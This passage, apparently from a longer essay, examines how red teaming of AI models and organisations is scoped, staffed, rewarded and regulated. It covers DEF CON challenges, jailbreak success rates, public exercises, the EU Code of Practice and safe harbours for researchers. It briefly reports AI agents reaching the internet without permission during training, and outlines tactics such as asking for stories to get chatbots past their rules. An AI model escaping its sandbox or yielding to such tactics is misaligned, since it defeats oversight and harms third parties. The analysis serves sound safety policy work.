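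Outside reviewers may create the same false confidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers an employee's access to its work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that six people could not audit such a company. In large security audits, he said, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time for, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Reviewers can reduce false confidence by listing what they did not examine, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack.

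### The cost of not testing

Giving up these tests would not remove the danger. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, during training, before the July test. The tendency AISI found in Mythos 5 could also have appeared elsewhere, since some of Anthropic's partners use the model without its cyber safeguards. An attack in a partner's network might have involved more valuable systems, with nobody watching for it.

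Ordinary companies face a similar choice. The government organisation that CISA broke into already had the flaws before the test, and CISA reported them, which a criminal would not have done. Four hours without gas is a serious loss, but the consultants could have tested the office network without stopping the pipelines if they had stayed within it.

The 2026 incidents are therefore a better argument for containing tests than for abandoning them. Checking a sandbox's internet access takes little effort compared with rebuilding Hugging Face's servers. Containment makes some tests less informative, because real attackers can use the internet and have no list of forbidden targets. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by letting agents reach only the outside services that a test needs. Some loss of realism seems acceptable anyway, because realism makes AISI's measurements more accurate but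 puts the risk on maintainers of public software projects, who never agreed to take part.

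## Who decides what is tested?

When a payroll company hires testers, it chooses the scope, the people, the number of days and what counts as a break-in. It also pays them and decides who may read the report. These choices can determine the result before testing begins.

### Passing and failing with the same server

Suppose the payroll server still has the payslip flaw, and the two clerks still change an employee's bank details whenever they get an email that appears to come from that employee. The same testers attack four times, for five days each, and the company fixes the payslip flaw after the second test.

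| Test | What the company allows | What the testers achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks on the server from the internet, without an account | Nothing | Pass |
| 2 | The same, with an employee's account | They read a colleague's payslip on the first day | Fail |
| 3 | The same as test 2, after the repair | Nothing | Pass |
| 4 | The same as test 3, plus emails to the clerks | A clerk redirects a salary | Fail |

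The server did not change between tests 1 and 2, or between tests 3 and 4. A director who saw only the reports on tests 1 and 3 would conclude that salaries had been safe all along. More time would not necessarily have helped in test 1. If the login page is secure, testers without an account may get no further in five weeks than in five days.

A company may have good reasons to restrict a test, but an attacker won't follow those restrictions. A passed test therefore means little unless the report lists what the testers were not allowed to do.

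### Half an hour or half a year

AI developers make similar choices, but in very different ways. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises. Five tested company models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

Some teams consisted of chosen experts, some of paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some of language models. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors could do only one. With so little time, they looked for weaknesses they could find quickly. Some kept attacking the same weak spot because it easily produced harmful answers, so harder attacks may have gone completely untested.

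Having many testers doesn't make up for short sessions. Suppose a certain jailbreak takes one person three hours, because each step depends on what he learned from the last. One tester with a free day would probably find it, but 2,000 people with 50 minutes each would not unless they shared notes, even though they would spend almost 1,700 hours in total.

Organisers also influence what is tested through the instructions they give. If they tell testers exactly what to look for, they learn only about dangers they had already thought of, but if they leave the task open, testers may spend their time on problems that hardly matter in practice.

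Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents, and their six cases differed in model, budget and purpose, so they couldn't measure how much the choice of team mattered. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises a wider range of other people's research. It concluded that results can depend significantly on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use, but it gives no figures for these effects. The ten professionals who attacked the university network had the same instructions and the same limit on hours but still reported mostly different flaws, so the choice of people alone can evidently make a large difference.

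### The charge of "security theater"

In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues criticized AI red teaming as security theater, a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. A recent US presidential order on AI had mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify who should do the testing, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be testing effectively in private, but they objected to politicians and companies presenting such a vague practice as an answer to every risk.

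All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Only three led to published examples of the findings, and none came with a full account of its cost. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the problems had gone away.

A testing team inside the company may never recommend stopping a release, because its employer wants the release to go ahead. Outside testers are more likely to recommend stopping it, but they usually have no power to enforce that. Feffer and colleagues suggested combining insiders and outsiders in one team, and requiring disclosure of what the team recommended and how the developer responded.

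Developers may have fixed the worst problems before release, so the fact that none withheld a model is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In each of the six cases, red teaming also found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. The criticism is therefore strongest against a developer who announces that a model "has been red teamed" without giving details. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions to elicit those details, such as whether the testers' resources matched a real attacker's and who was responsible for the repairs.

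### What counts as a success

Testers also need to know what they are trying to achieve, but people disagree about this. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they studied. Of these, 69 were about harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt purely with harms that nearly everybody would recognise, such as leaks of private data.

At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers used a points system to decide what was tested. The broadcaster KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group. The White House science office had helped to design the challenges, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). Over two and a half days, 2,244 people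 attacked eight models in 21 challenges. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reported 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. That is about eight conversations per person, each a short attack averaging about nine messages.

The success rate depended heavily on the challenge. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported rates of 76% for getting chatbots to produce faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false statements about the law. Getting a chatbot to break its rules openly was harder. With the same models and crowd, an organiser who had set only the mathematics challenge would have reported much weaker chatbots than one who had set only the legal challenge. It is also debatable whether a chatbot that gets a sum wrong has failed a security test.

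The event couldn't show which company's model was safest. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The published data also don't identify the companies. Employees of Cohere and Google, which both develop such models, helped write the report, though the writers described their analysis as independent.

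The report found that the best attacks looked much like ordinary use. Participants often succeeded by asking for a story or by speaking with authority about a subject, which made the chatbot more likely to agree with them. A well-meaning user could do the same by accident and get the answer he wanted to hear instead of a correct one.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that most tests stop too early. The testers count a harmful answer as a success without checking whether anyone could do more damage with it than with a search engine. The paper proposes dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it.

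Suppose 40 people use a search engine to write an email that would fool a payroll clerk, and 20 succeed. Another 40 also have a chatbot, and 22 succeed. That is 1.1 times as many, so the chatbot hardly helps. If the task is instead to write a working malicious program, and 2 people succeed without the chatbot and 10 with it, the ratio is 5. A red team that only looked for forbidden answers would report a success in both cases.

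This is a better definition of success for judging danger, but it has problems too. The ratio is also 5 if the chatbot raises the share of people who succeed from one in a million to five in a million. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The trials can take months, while a red team can produce a result in an afternoon. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks, and results on those may not predict results on harmful ones.

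### Letting outsiders test

If the developer's choices distort the result, one remedy is to let other people choose what is tested. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public exercises run with government bodies. They say company teams are too uniform, know too much about what they are testing, and rely on the company's own list of harms.

In the first of three exercises in 2024, run with NIST, any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people took part. They tried to get one system to give harmful advice about food, another to plan nonsensical journeys and a third to reveal the endings of films. For the second exercise, organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference. In the third, run with a Singapore government agency, participants looked for cultural bias across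 nine countries and languages. A company team in California would probably have missed some of what people from those countries noticed. The results also gave Singapore material for new tests.

The paper describes how the exercises worked but reports few results, so it can't show that public teams find more than company teams do. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that organised all three exercises. Developers also kept some control over what was tested. In the second exercise, model owners had to apply to have their models tested, so a developer with something to hide could stay away.

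Public events can become more rigorous. When DEF CON repeated its exercise in 2024, a single jailbreak was no longer enough. Shea-Blymyer's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explained that participants had to find flaws that the model card (the developer's published description of the model) didn't mention. Judges assessed their submissions. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the new emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

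Small details of the rules still matter. In an exercise at Salesforce, a software company, testers could remain anonymous, and most of the unconventional attacks came from those who did. But the testers reported their own successes. Because the company used these reports to calculate the attack success rate and rank people for prizes, testers had a reason to overstate their successes. Money can attract better attackers. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute offered cash prizes in a public contest on AI agents, and participants got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour many times.

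Some subjects are too dangerous for public testing. An organiser can invite the public to extract film endings from a chatbot, but not instructions for making a pathogen. Small, vetted teams will probably continue to test for the worst dangers, and their independence and access matter more than their size.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce risks to society as a whole. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2026. The testing must reflect the state of the art, but the article sets no minimum number of hours and doesn't require outside testers or access to a model's internals.

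The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers who don't sign must show in some other adequate way that they comply.

Signatories of the Code have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Their testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its internal numbers. They also need enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. That period includes designing the test and analysing the results, so the attack itself will be shorter. The EU's rules for large banks require the attack alone to last at least 12 weeks.

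The Code is more exact about theft of the model itself. Signatories must protect the model against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who start with no access and spend several months and up to €1 million. To check these defences, signatories must arrange frequent red teaming "as appropriate", but they don't have to hire testers with a comparable budget.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially or otherwise. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

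An interest group objected to an earlier draft of the Code in a submission published in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament. It said that giving outsiders enough time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice. Under the final Code, outsiders are to get "adequate" access, which can be interpreted in different ways.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but an audit will involve a determined attack only if its requirements include one. In September 2026, leading developers made voluntary commitments on outside auditors and on evaluators who work inside the company, as six METR researchers now do at Anthropic. Evaluators with an employee's access can see much more than a customer can. But access doesn't determine how many hours anyone spends attacking the model, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment.

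### Testers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses an account may be unable to continue other work that depends on the same model.

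Fear of suspension or a lawsuit can influence what researchers study. Some might choose milder attacks, or share serious findings only with close contacts. The public record would then make models look safer than they are. These observations come from informal discussions among one paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Under guidance from 2022, US prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The guidance defines this as work to find or correct security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

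Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that universities or non-profit organisations vet people in advance, or that developers offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspend. Some companies already had access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues thought the programmes favoured people with connections to the company. Even a full safe harbour would have limits, because a developer can't make promises on behalf of a prosecutor, or of a customer whose data a tester exposes.

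The EU Code contains part of this proposal. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who avoid disrupting the service, misusing private data or endangering the public. They must not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would make an attack much easier. But this protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so anyone who tests without applying would still risk retaliation.

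A bug bounty is more open, since anyone who follows the owner's published rules may attack the system. The owner still decides which flaws to pay for. If a developer rewards flaws in its website but not jailbreaks, people who need the money will look at the website. The EU Code lists bug bounties as one way to watch for problems after a model's release, and recommends them for testing the security of publicly accessible systems. It doesn't set payment amounts or require a bounty for jailbreaks. The curl project's experience suggests that an owner also needs enough staff to read the reports.

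For the payroll company, a short notice to its employees might be enough. It could promise not to punish anybody who comes across a flaw, looks no further than necessary and reports it at once. An employee who mistypes a number and sees a colleague's payslip would then have less reason to keep quiet.
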